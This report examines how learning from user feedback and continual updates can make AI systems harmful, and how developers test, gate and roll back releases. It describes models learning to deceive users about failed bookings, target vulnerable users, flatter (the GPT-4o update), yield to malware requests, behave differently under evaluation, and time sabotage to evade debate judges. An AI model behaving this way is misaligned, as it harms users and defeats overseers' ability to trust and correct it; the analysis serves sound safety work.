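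In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages and no profile distinguished them, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded harmful behaviour, because it mistook them for vulnerable users.

### Why cleaning the batch only partly worked

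A developer who works in batches can clean the feedback before training on it. Williams and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The researchers first mixed in examples from public datasets that developers use to teach models to be helpful and harmless. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

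The tests were poor at finding the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The behaviour depended on clues about the user that the test questions didn't contain. The researchers argue that a developer may have to inspect conversations like the ones in the training data to find it.

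In the other approach, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale, removing anything rated above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best on every task.

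The filter failed for different reasons in different tasks. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But admitting the failure still earned a low rating, so the model learned to put users off instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive.

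Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped a human reviewer either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Do real users reward harmful answers?

The simulated users gave ratings as instructed, so the experiment shows what happens when a chatbot is trained on such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the advice task was based on the assumption that people who did the harmful thing would enjoy it and reward the chatbot afterwards.

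Williams and colleagues accept these limits but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough. They did not repeat the experiment with real people because that would have been costly and possibly unethical. Instead, they point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Evaluators in such studies are in one respect harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them as individuals.

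Later research has found signs of the same incentive in real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

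Among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and wishing they had trusted their own intuition.

This doesn't prove that training on the ratings would make Claude worse, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, not just a momentary one. But the study shows that some real users approve of answers that may harm them, which the simulation had to assume. A separate reward model might not correct for this. The team tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more harmful option too.

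Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. This is well below the 2% in the simulation, although the simulation defined vulnerable users differently, by how they rated. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the minority shrank. At a rate of one in 300, a batch of a million conversations would still include about 3,300 with signs of severe vulnerability.

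*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers gave participants real stakes in their decisions, and separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A developer needs both measurements to judge a case like the booking task. A filter can search a transcript for known tactics, but finding out whether a mild remark about the weather makes people give up a trip requires testing it with people.

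Neither study tested the 2024 result directly, which would require training a model on real users' ratings over several rounds and then checking whether it treated vulnerable people differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A tested batch update can still go wrong with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks.

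OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. For each update, the company typically tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model, then tests that model. During training, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

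The April update included changes meant to use user feedback, memory and recent data better. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

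OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems when combined. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8.

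| Change | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Add user ratings, with a weight of 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Halve the weight of the main signal | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Together, the two changes make training favour flattery. Either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so a developer who tested them separately would find no reason to reject them.

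OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

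Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, citing the positive response from users in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

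The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings will become more agreeable and then score well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings. The staff's impressions were the only evidence from the trial period based on people judging the model against what OpenAI wanted it to be.

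The update began reaching users on Thursday, 24 April, and the release finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, 28 April, it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

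OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even if the only evidence was indirect or came from people's impressions. It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates to volunteers first. It would also announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done in April because it expected the changes to be subtle. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would change how it used feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

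The first of these promises addresses the April decision most directly, because it would have allowed the staff's unease to stop the release. A sycophancy test would catch the same fault next time, but not a different one that nobody thought to measure. Trying updates on volunteers might help if OpenAI asks them detailed questions, but their ratings could be as misleading as those in the A/B test.

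### Hostile ratings and how to limit them

The people who rated GPT-4o were presumably giving their honest opinions, but others may rate answers to change a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's ratings can alter what a model tells everyone. They worked with small open models and could not test the private safeguards that commercial systems may have. They call for developers to audit user feedback more carefully and defend better against its misuse.

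One defence is to limit how much any person can contribute. Suppose 10,000 customers leave one rating each and another customer leaves 1,000. That customer accounts for 9% of the ratings, but only 0.05% if the developer counts no more than five from each person. Five may still be too many on a narrow subject. If only 20 other ratings concern refunds for opened headphones, five from that customer would make up a fifth of the total. The developer can also limit how many ratings it counts from each person on each subject. Both limits depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

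Another defence is to look for unusual clusters of feedback. A single hostile rating may look ordinary, but a reviewer with a week's batch can see that ratings on one subject have jumped from five to 300, or that most of them came from new accounts and used the same wording. Software can find these patterns, but a person should then check what the users claim, because honest people also produce clusters. The fifty customers who remembered an expired holiday offer would look like a campaign, and so would customers reporting a real fault.

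PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a catalogue of defences from MITRE, recommends recording where training data came from, checking the data for tampering, and testing the trained model for signs of poisoning. Even if the other two measures fail, the records let a developer find everything that came from a hostile source and rebuild the model without it.

Developers can also stop ratings from affecting some subjects. The shop could let customers influence how long or friendly the assistant's answers are but take every fact about refunds from its policy document. This is hard to guarantee when feedback changes the model's weights, since a good rating for a friendly answer also rewards whatever it says about refunds. Leaving conversations about refunds out of the training batch would be safest.

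These defences would probably all miss the vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, because those users could each have a single account, rate no more often than anyone else and give their honest opinions. It would be more useful to send the model the same message with different user profiles and compare the advice, as the researchers did. But this finds only the differences that developers think to look for, and few would test whether people who like red get worse advice than people who like blue.

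### What the delay can be used for

Batching lets a developer inspect the feedback and the new model before it reaches most users, but this only helps if someone knows what to look for and has the authority to stop the release. OpenAI had this chance, and some of its staff noticed that something was wrong, but the company released the model anyway. Batching also does not change which responses are rewarded. If users rate a false booking confirmation higher than an honest error message, training on those ratings once a month will teach the model to give false confirmations, just as training on them every hour would.

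A batch release can spread a fault faster than some online systems do. A false rule in one customer's private memory affects only that customer, but OpenAI's update reached ChatGPT's users in about two days.

But a developer can use the delay to get better feedback. In the booking task, the user gives a thumbs-up because the model says the flight is booked, and only learns at the airport that it isn't. An online system that learns within the hour has only the thumbs-up. A developer who waits can check the airline's records, or ask the user again after the trip, and train on the result instead. The wait has to be long enough for someone to discover the mistake, so a nightly batch wouldn't help with a flight three months away.

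Personal advice is harder, because there may be no record to check and no day when the user discovers that the advice was bad. Some people in the Claude study came to regret what they had done, but nobody would have known if they hadn't said so in a conversation. A developer could ask users weeks later whether they still thought the advice was good, but many would not reply, and those the assistant had convinced of something false might still rate it highly.

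## How much testing does each update need, and what if the system never stops changing?

Most of the checking before an update happens at the release gate, the tests and approvals that the update must pass before users receive it. The longer this takes, the longer users stay on the old version, with any faults the update was meant to fix.

### What happens at a release gate

A typical gate begins with automated tests, in which the new checkpoint answers a fixed set of questions and software grades the answers. People who know how the system should behave then use the checkpoint for a few hours or days. If they are satisfied, the developer releases the update to a small share of users, compares the results with everyone else's, and gradually increases the share. The developer keeps monitoring the update after the full release and has the old checkpoint ready for a rollback.

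Failing a test doesn't always stop a release. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its safety evaluations could block a launch, but it used tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress. It reserved some demanding checks, including red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), for its most capable models and for risky new products. After the update failed, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't treat any launch as small.

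A minor change in training can have large effects, so the harm an update could do seems a better guide to how much testing it needs than the size of the change. A change to how a shop's AI assistant greets customers needs less testing than a change to its refund answers, though someone should still check that the new greeting hasn't affected those answers.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 920. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and broken 40 tests that used to pass. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated updates to self-driving software, counts the cases that get worse and compares each update with the version deployed at the start. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each lose half a point can all seem harmless while the system loses five points.

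Tests are more informative if they resemble real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how a candidate model writes new responses to messages from earlier conversations, with protections for users' privacy. OpenAI reported that this improved its estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. However, the old messages can't show how people would react to the new responses.

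Staff can supply those reactions before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

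### How long should a small release last?

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and an update contains a fault that harms the user in 1 of every 10,000. If the developer released the update to everyone, it would harm about 100 people a day. If only 1% of conversations used the new version, it would harm about one person a day.

If cases arrive independently and someone recognises every one, the chance of seeing at least one within t days is

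1 − e^(−rt),

where r is the expected number of cases per day. With r = 1, the chance is 63% after one day and 95% after three. A five-hour trial gives only about 19%, so four times out of five the developer would see nothing wrong.

| Share of conversations | Harmful cases per day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one | Further cases if rollback takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 days | 1 |
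| 10% | 10 | 7 hours | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 43 minutes | 100 |

In each row, about three people would be harmed in the time given in the third column. A small release reduces the harm after that, when the fault has been discovered but the developer has not yet withdrawn the update. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

A developer who releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, would need to give each one to about 14% of users to have the same 95% chance within one cycle. A five-hour trial on 1% of users covers about 2,100 conversations. If none of them shows a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 700.

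These figures are optimistic. If staff recognise only one harmful case in ten, the three-day trial has to last a month. Some faults also appear only under certain conditions, so a trial in June may miss faults triggered by questions people ask before a tax deadline in January.

One harmful case may not be enough to stop a release, since the old version probably causes some harm too. If the old version harms 1 person in 20,000 and the new one 1 in 10,000, a three-day trial on 1% of conversations would produce about three cases where the old version would have produced one or two. Nobody could tell from those numbers that the update had doubled the harm. Detecting the difference would take a larger trial or a test aimed at the suspected fault.

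### When waiting does more harm than releasing

The trial also delays the correction the update was meant to make. Suppose the old version gives a wrong answer in 1 conversation in 1,000, and the update fixes this. If the system handles 3 million conversations during a three-day trial and only 1% of them use the update, the other 99% produce 2,970 wrong answers that the update would have prevented.

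Suppose too that one update in ten contains the hidden fault from the calculation above. A faulty update would harm about 100 people if the developer released it to everyone and needed a day to roll it back, but about two with the trial. The trial therefore prevents roughly ten harmful cases per update on average, but allows 2,970 old errors to occur. It is worth running only if a new harm is at least about 300 times as bad as an old error.

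If the old error is an outdated opening time and the update might introduce dangerous medical advice, the developer should wait and test it first. If the assistant is already giving dangerous advice and the update stops it, releasing a risky correction may be better than letting that advice continue for three more days. A developer can often avoid this choice by switching off the affected feature while testing the correction.

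### Mistakes in training and mistakes in deployment

A release gate works partly because it separates training, when mistakes do little harm, from deployment, when they can do much more. During ordinary training, a model can give thousands of bad answers without anyone acting on them. It needs to give some, because it has to try an answer before it can learn that the answer is bad. In deployment, the same mistake can cost a customer money.

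A system that learns from live users by sometimes trying unfamiliar answers is experimenting on the people it serves. If it does this in 5% of a million daily conversations, it runs 50,000 experiments a day. In a code editor, most failed experiments distract a programmer only briefly, but a support assistant might tell customers they can get refunds the company doesn't offer.

A developer can limit the harm by letting the system experiment only with things that are easy to undo, such as the order in which it presents options. Developers should run experiments on prices or medical advice in a simulation, even though the system learns less from simulated users than from real ones.

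### CodeBot and the expiry of tests

A test result describes the version that the developer tested. It applies until the next release if the weights stay fixed, but becomes a less reliable guide with every update if they keep changing.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and follows standard guidelines for secure code. With offline processing, the developer freezes CodeBot's weights until a second version has passed its own tests. With continual learning (lasting changes to a system during deployment), the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

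Barez imagines CodeBot working for six months with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. Nobody tries to teach it anything dangerous, but it becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the earlier test of its abilities is out of date.

CodeBot's refusals also weaken. Some users object that they are security professionals and need the code for an authorised test, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns to give in when they object. The ratings can't correct this, because an attacker who gets working malware is satisfied too, and the victim of the attack doesn't rate the conversation.

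Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and to answer them more carefully than ordinary users' questions. Repeating the original tests would then give reassuring results that no longer reflected normal use.

CodeBot is hypothetical, but single rounds of training have had comparable side effects. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) cites research in which training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety behaviour. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more inclined to talk about goblins. Both cases show that training can change a model in ways that the training examples wouldn't lead you to expect, though neither shows how fast a live product would drift.

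Barez thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models. Cursor's Composer already comes close to CodeBot, but each tested checkpoint stays fixed until the next one replaces it. The test results therefore apply to the exact model people use for the next few hours, even if the tests are narrower than those for a major release.

### Limiting and recording the drift

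One of Barez's proposals is a drift limit. The developer would measure how far the current system has moved from the version evaluators tested, and have to repeat the tests once the distance passed a threshold. Measuring from the tested version matters because, as in the driving benchmark, many small steps can add up.

Choosing a distance measure is difficult. KL divergence, which Tang and colleagues used, is an obvious candidate, but an average over all conversations can miss a dangerous change in a few of them. Suppose the tested version refused malware requests 99% of the time, the current version refuses half of them, and such requests make up 1 conversation in 10,000. If each reply is treated as either a refusal or an acceptance, the divergence is about 1.6 on those requests but only 0.00016 when averaged over all conversations. If the current version also starts 70% of its replies with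 "Sure" instead of 50%, that harmless change alone adds about 0.08, roughly 500 times as much as the drop in refusals.

A useful limit would therefore need separate measurements for sensitive subjects. The developer could let the tone change freely but run new tests as soon as refusals of malware requests fell by a few percentage points.

Barez also proposes detailed logs of what the system learned during deployment, so that investigators can work out how its behaviour changed. Without them, investigators would struggle to tell whether an incident was caused by the original training, something the system learned later, or both.

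Another proposal is to keep the parts of a system that produce safe behaviour stable and let only the other parts learn. Current models aren't divided this way. The training that taught CodeBot to refuse malware requests changed the same weights that later updates will change. A developer can put a separate, fixed filter around the model, but a filter that recognises today's harmful answers may miss new kinds of harmful answers.

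Under continuous certification, approval would depend on continued monitoring, and regulators could see the model's behavior in real time. Barez suggests that researchers might also examine the model's internal features. If they knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change before it appeared in the answers. Barez accepts that none of these proposals is fully developed and that the tools for such internal checks do not yet exist.

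Repeated testing can spoil the tests. If CodeBot learns from all its conversations, including those with evaluators, it may become good at passing tests without becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend pausing the system's learning during each test. *LiSA* (2026) takes a similar precaution when simulating a guardrail, a program that decides whether to allow or refuse an AI system's actions. Each day the guardrail receives corrections for the cases it got wrong and updates its memory. The researchers then test it on a fixed set of cases that they never use for corrections. They keep all variants of a scenario in the same group, either test or correction, so that no near-copy of a test case appears in the corrections.

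Even then, a developer who releases whichever version scores best will gradually select for whatever raises test scores. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly reduces this problem, but makes it harder to compare this month's score with last year's.

### When there are too many versions to test

Testing every update is feasible if one company releases a few checkpoints a day, but impractical if each customer's system learns separately. Chan imagines that every company in the Fortune 500 has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. If each version needed an hour-long round of tests, 30,000 rounds would have to run at all times.

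Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the problem can arise even when a system's weights stay the same, because an assistant with a lasting memory can behave differently for each user. Many products already have such a memory. They propose testing the ways a system can develop, which they call its trajectories. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of simulated conversations, some friendly and some hostile, and test them at intervals. They would then use the results to train a program that forecasts how a deployed copy is likely to change, so that the developer could pause its learning or restore an earlier version in time.

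A developer would learn more from this than from testing the system on its first day. For instance, a company could find that 3% of copies become too willing to approve refunds after a month of arguing with customers, and then reset the copies' memories every two weeks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why the forecasts may nevertheless fail. Two copies with almost identical histories could end up behaving very differently, just as tiny differences in today's weather make a forecast for next month useless. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the harmful one. No number of good runs can rule out a problem, although one bad run is enough to prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues advise developers to choose learning methods that keep behaviour predictable, and to limit how much a system learns before someone checks it.

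Chan suggests a kind of test that takes less work for systems whose correct answers change over time. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. A tester can check that the car's behavior matches in both conditions without knowing the current laws. The shop could ask its assistant the same refund question politely and angrily, and investigate if the answers differ. A test like this can run after every update, but it misses any error that affects both answers equally. Chan doubts that it would be enough, even combined with programs that screen answers as the system produces them.

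### What continual learning might improve

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, classifies changes by how much they can alter a system and whether people can read them. Notes in a text file are limited and readable, while unlimited changes to the weights could carry a system arbitrarily far from the tested version. The post finds nearly all the risks of continual learning much more severe in systems whose weights can change without limit.

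The post describes deployment as another phase of training, in which nobody chose the tasks with safety in mind. A developer can remove training exercises that reward cheating, but has less control over what customers reward. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and a system judged by sales could similarly learn to manipulate buyers. Systems that share a memory could pass these habits to each other.

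The system could also retain its own conclusions. An assistant told to be both helpful and harmless may find that these aims conflict and decide which should come first. At present, that decision is usually lost when the conversation ends, but a system that saved it could apply it to every user.

Tests before release would become less informative because a system in use for months has a long history that evaluators can't easily imitate. They could fill a test system's memory with invented events, but real memories record how one event led to another, sometimes over many weeks. Periodically testing copies of deployed systems would avoid the need to imitate this history, but it would be expensive.

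The post also claims several benefits. A memory in plain language gives supervisors something to inspect besides the system's actions and its reasoning at the time. A system that remembers what it did could explain its past decisions better, if it is honest. If it behaves badly in an unforeseen situation, the developer could retrain it quickly instead of waiting for the next major release, and retraining might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt.

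The last of these matters most in practice, because the ability to change a deployed system quickly, which is usually a worry because it can spread an error, can also be used to remove one. The post acknowledges that a method good at teaching new skills might not be as good at correcting behaviour. As a safeguard, it suggests giving a system a little training in its intended character before each redeployment.

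It expects that companies will probably not offer systems that change in unlimited, unreadable ways to the public, at least if readable memory proves good enough for most jobs. They might use such systems internally and release tested snapshots. Competition could change this, particularly if freely available systems without limits on how they change turned out to be much more capable.

### The case for retraining often

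A frozen system also becomes less useful over time. A version of CodeBot trained in January doesn't know about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake after a user has corrected it a hundred times. It still performs as it did in testing, but the conditions in which people use it have changed.

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why frequent retraining might be enough in some settings. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the questions change, the system does badly until the developer trains it on what went wrong, but the losses are small, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every difficult case.

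The formal version uses two quantities. The most that any single decision can cost is ρ, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The product ρk is the damage that the system can do before retraining takes effect. The aim is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want, to grow no faster than

ρk√T.

If T becomes 100 times larger, this limit becomes only ten times larger, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

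Suppose a wrong answer about headphones costs the shop at most £60, and 40 customers a day ask about them. If the shop retrains its assistant every night, k is about 40 and ρk is £2,400. With weekly retraining, ρk is £16,800. A three-day trial before each release adds another £7,200 of possible damage, because the old version answers 120 more questions during the trial.

Christiano's proof compares each decision with the best one available at that moment, assuming that the system behaves perfectly afterwards. The difference between them includes all the later consequences of the decision, and the sum of these differences is the total loss. If training could measure the differences exactly, it would be reducing the total loss, which is the quantity that matters.

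For convex problems, where the loss function is shaped like a bowl with no misleading dips, mathematicians have proved that the standard training method keeps the total loss within a limit of this kind. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano still expects a similar limit to hold as long as training can find the well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. He presents this as a judgement that experiments could overturn.

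He offered the low-stakes setting as a simplified research problem, not as advice to companies. It separates the difficulty of defining good behaviour from that of ensuring that a system never fails badly.

### Where the low-stakes conditions fail

The argument assumes that training rewards the right thing. If users prefer a hidden failure to an honest report of one, as in the simulated booking task, faster retraining doesn't help. It does help with errors that someone can check soon afterwards, such as a wrong opening time or a program that crashes.

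Late feedback weakens the argument too, because k includes every decision the system makes before anyone discovers a mistake. If mistakes take three months to discover, retraining every night doesn't reduce k.

Some decisions can do too much harm, however quickly the developer can retrain. A shop can correct a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the harm to a customer who followed dangerous advice about a battery. That injury would barely change an average over all the shop's conversations. The shop might call its assistant low-stakes because it handles millions of trivial questions, even though a few of its answers matter a great deal to the people who receive them.

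Small decisions can also add up. Christiano describes a world in which every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, the situation can gradually deteriorate if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. Retraining doesn't prevent this, because nobody recognises the individual steps as mistakes. OpenAI reached the related conclusion that supervisors of its model for long tasks had to check what a whole sequence of actions was working towards, as well as whether each action was allowed.

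*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's idea to a setting designed to satisfy its conditions. An AI agent does research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. After the agent has worked for about 12 hours and delivered a paper, the developer resets the data centre. Other AI systems debate whether the agent's actions and claims are right, and a model trained to imitate human judges decides the debates. The agent is continually retrained on the results.

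The safety argument is that an agent that rarely acts badly is very unlikely to do serious damage in one session. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a session contains 1,000 actions, and sabotaging a research project would take at least ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one session is about 1 in 9 million.

But an agent trying to cause harm wouldn't make independent mistakes. It could save its bad actions for cases the judges are likely to get wrong, or find a way to continue a plan after the reset. Retraining might also make it more capable, so that it needed only three bad actions instead of ten. With three, the chance is about 1 in 12 even if the mistakes are independent.

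Buhl and colleagues list these weaknesses and do not consider the argument strong given the techniques they had. For high-stakes uses, they suggest correcting the system before it acts. The system would propose several actions, which would be assessed through debate, and it would be trained on the results before carrying out any of them.

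## Can corrections be kept as readable rules instead of changed weights?

A system can store a correction in structured memory instead of retraining the model. When someone asks a related question, the system looks up the correction and adds it to the prompt. The weights stay the same, so the model answers differently only when the correction is in its prompt.

Readable rules help most when a correction turns out to be wrong, like the shop's false refund rule. An employee can search the memory for "headphones" and delete the rule, and the next customer gets the answer the model would have given without it. Training leaves no rule to delete, because it spreads each correction across many parameters that also affect other answers. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and notes that researchers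 can't yet do it reliably.

A developer can also test a rule by running the same tasks with and without it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* with an agent that shopped on a simulated website. One stored procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing only that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

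Changed weights, however, need no lookup, add nothing to the prompt, and can capture habits that are hard to put into words, such as a tone that thousands of users have rated highly. A stored rule shows only what the model received, and the model may still ignore it or apply it to the wrong case. Written rules therefore work better for facts, policies and clear exceptions than for style.

### MemPrompt and TeachMe

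Two systems from 2022 kept users' corrections in a memory and consulted it when answering questions. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of questions it had misunderstood, each paired with the user's clarification. In the paper's example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the clarification and adds it to the question.

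GPT-3 also wrote out how it had understood each question, so users could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. With simulated users, the share of questions about word relationships that it understood rose from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with the most recent clarifications, relevant or not, reached only 80% and cost about three times as much. Madaan and colleagues expected such a memory to prevent repeated mistakes for the few weeks or months between rounds of retraining, while collecting examples for the next version.

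*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that lists the facts behind each answer so that users can find the false one. In one example, it answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user replies that pennies are made of copper, but the system's next attempt relies on the false statement that magnets attract copper, which the user also corrects. The system stores both of the user's statements in its memory and then answers correctly when the user asks about a copper pan.

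Eight of the researchers' colleagues taught TeachMe by correcting its answers to five questions. Its accuracy on 26 other questions about the same facts rose from 38% to 55%. Across the eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

### How stored rules fail

A rule has no effect if the system doesn't find it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after simulated teaching. In 27 of them, the memory contained the necessary fact but the search missed it. In another 12, the fact was not in the memory.

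Retrieving an irrelevant rule can also cause errors. TeachMe originally answered correctly that salmon use gills to breathe. After teaching, it retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, which has nothing to do with gills. The extra text changed the answer scores just enough for TeachMe to choose penguins instead of salmon.

Rules can conflict when users disagree, or when each is right about a different situation. One customer may report that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and another that it accepts them for 14, because one bought online and the other in a store. If the stored rules don't include where the purchase was made, the assistant has no good way to choose between them.

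A single rule can also be too broad because it is missing a condition. When models turn an example into a rule, they often drop details that matter. Zhang and colleagues found this with an agent that performed household tasks in a text simulation. Some tasks required it to move an object, and others required it to clean the object first. Lessons from one kind of task lost the conditions for when they applied, and then misled the agent on the other kind.

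Even correct rules can become too numerous for a model to follow reliably. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test that asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included only 68% of them. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones, so a rule added at the end of such a list is more likely to be broken.

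Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, almost no answer from any of the five models followed every rule once there were 80, whatever the format. This can happen even if a model rarely breaks any individual rule. If it follows each rule 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all 80 in about 45% of its answers (0.99^80). At 95% per rule, the figure is under 2%.

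A system can avoid long lists by retrieving only a few rules for each question, but then it depends on the search again.

### How LiSA turns reports into rules

The *LiSA* system, from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, is designed to limit both conflicts and overgeneralisation. Its guardrail runs online with fixed weights and uses the system's current rules to allow or refuse each action that an AI agent proposes. When the guardrail decides wrongly, users can report the error and the decision it should have made. The system logs these reports but doesn't act on them until the end of the day.

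An offline process then updates the rules. A larger model reads the day's reports and writes up to three broad rules, leaving out names and other incidental details. One such rule allowed people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclosed nothing protected.

Software compares all the broad rules and groups those with nearly the same meaning. It keeps one existing wording from each group and adds up the group's reports for and against the rule. No model rewrites the result, so the wording can't drift with each update.

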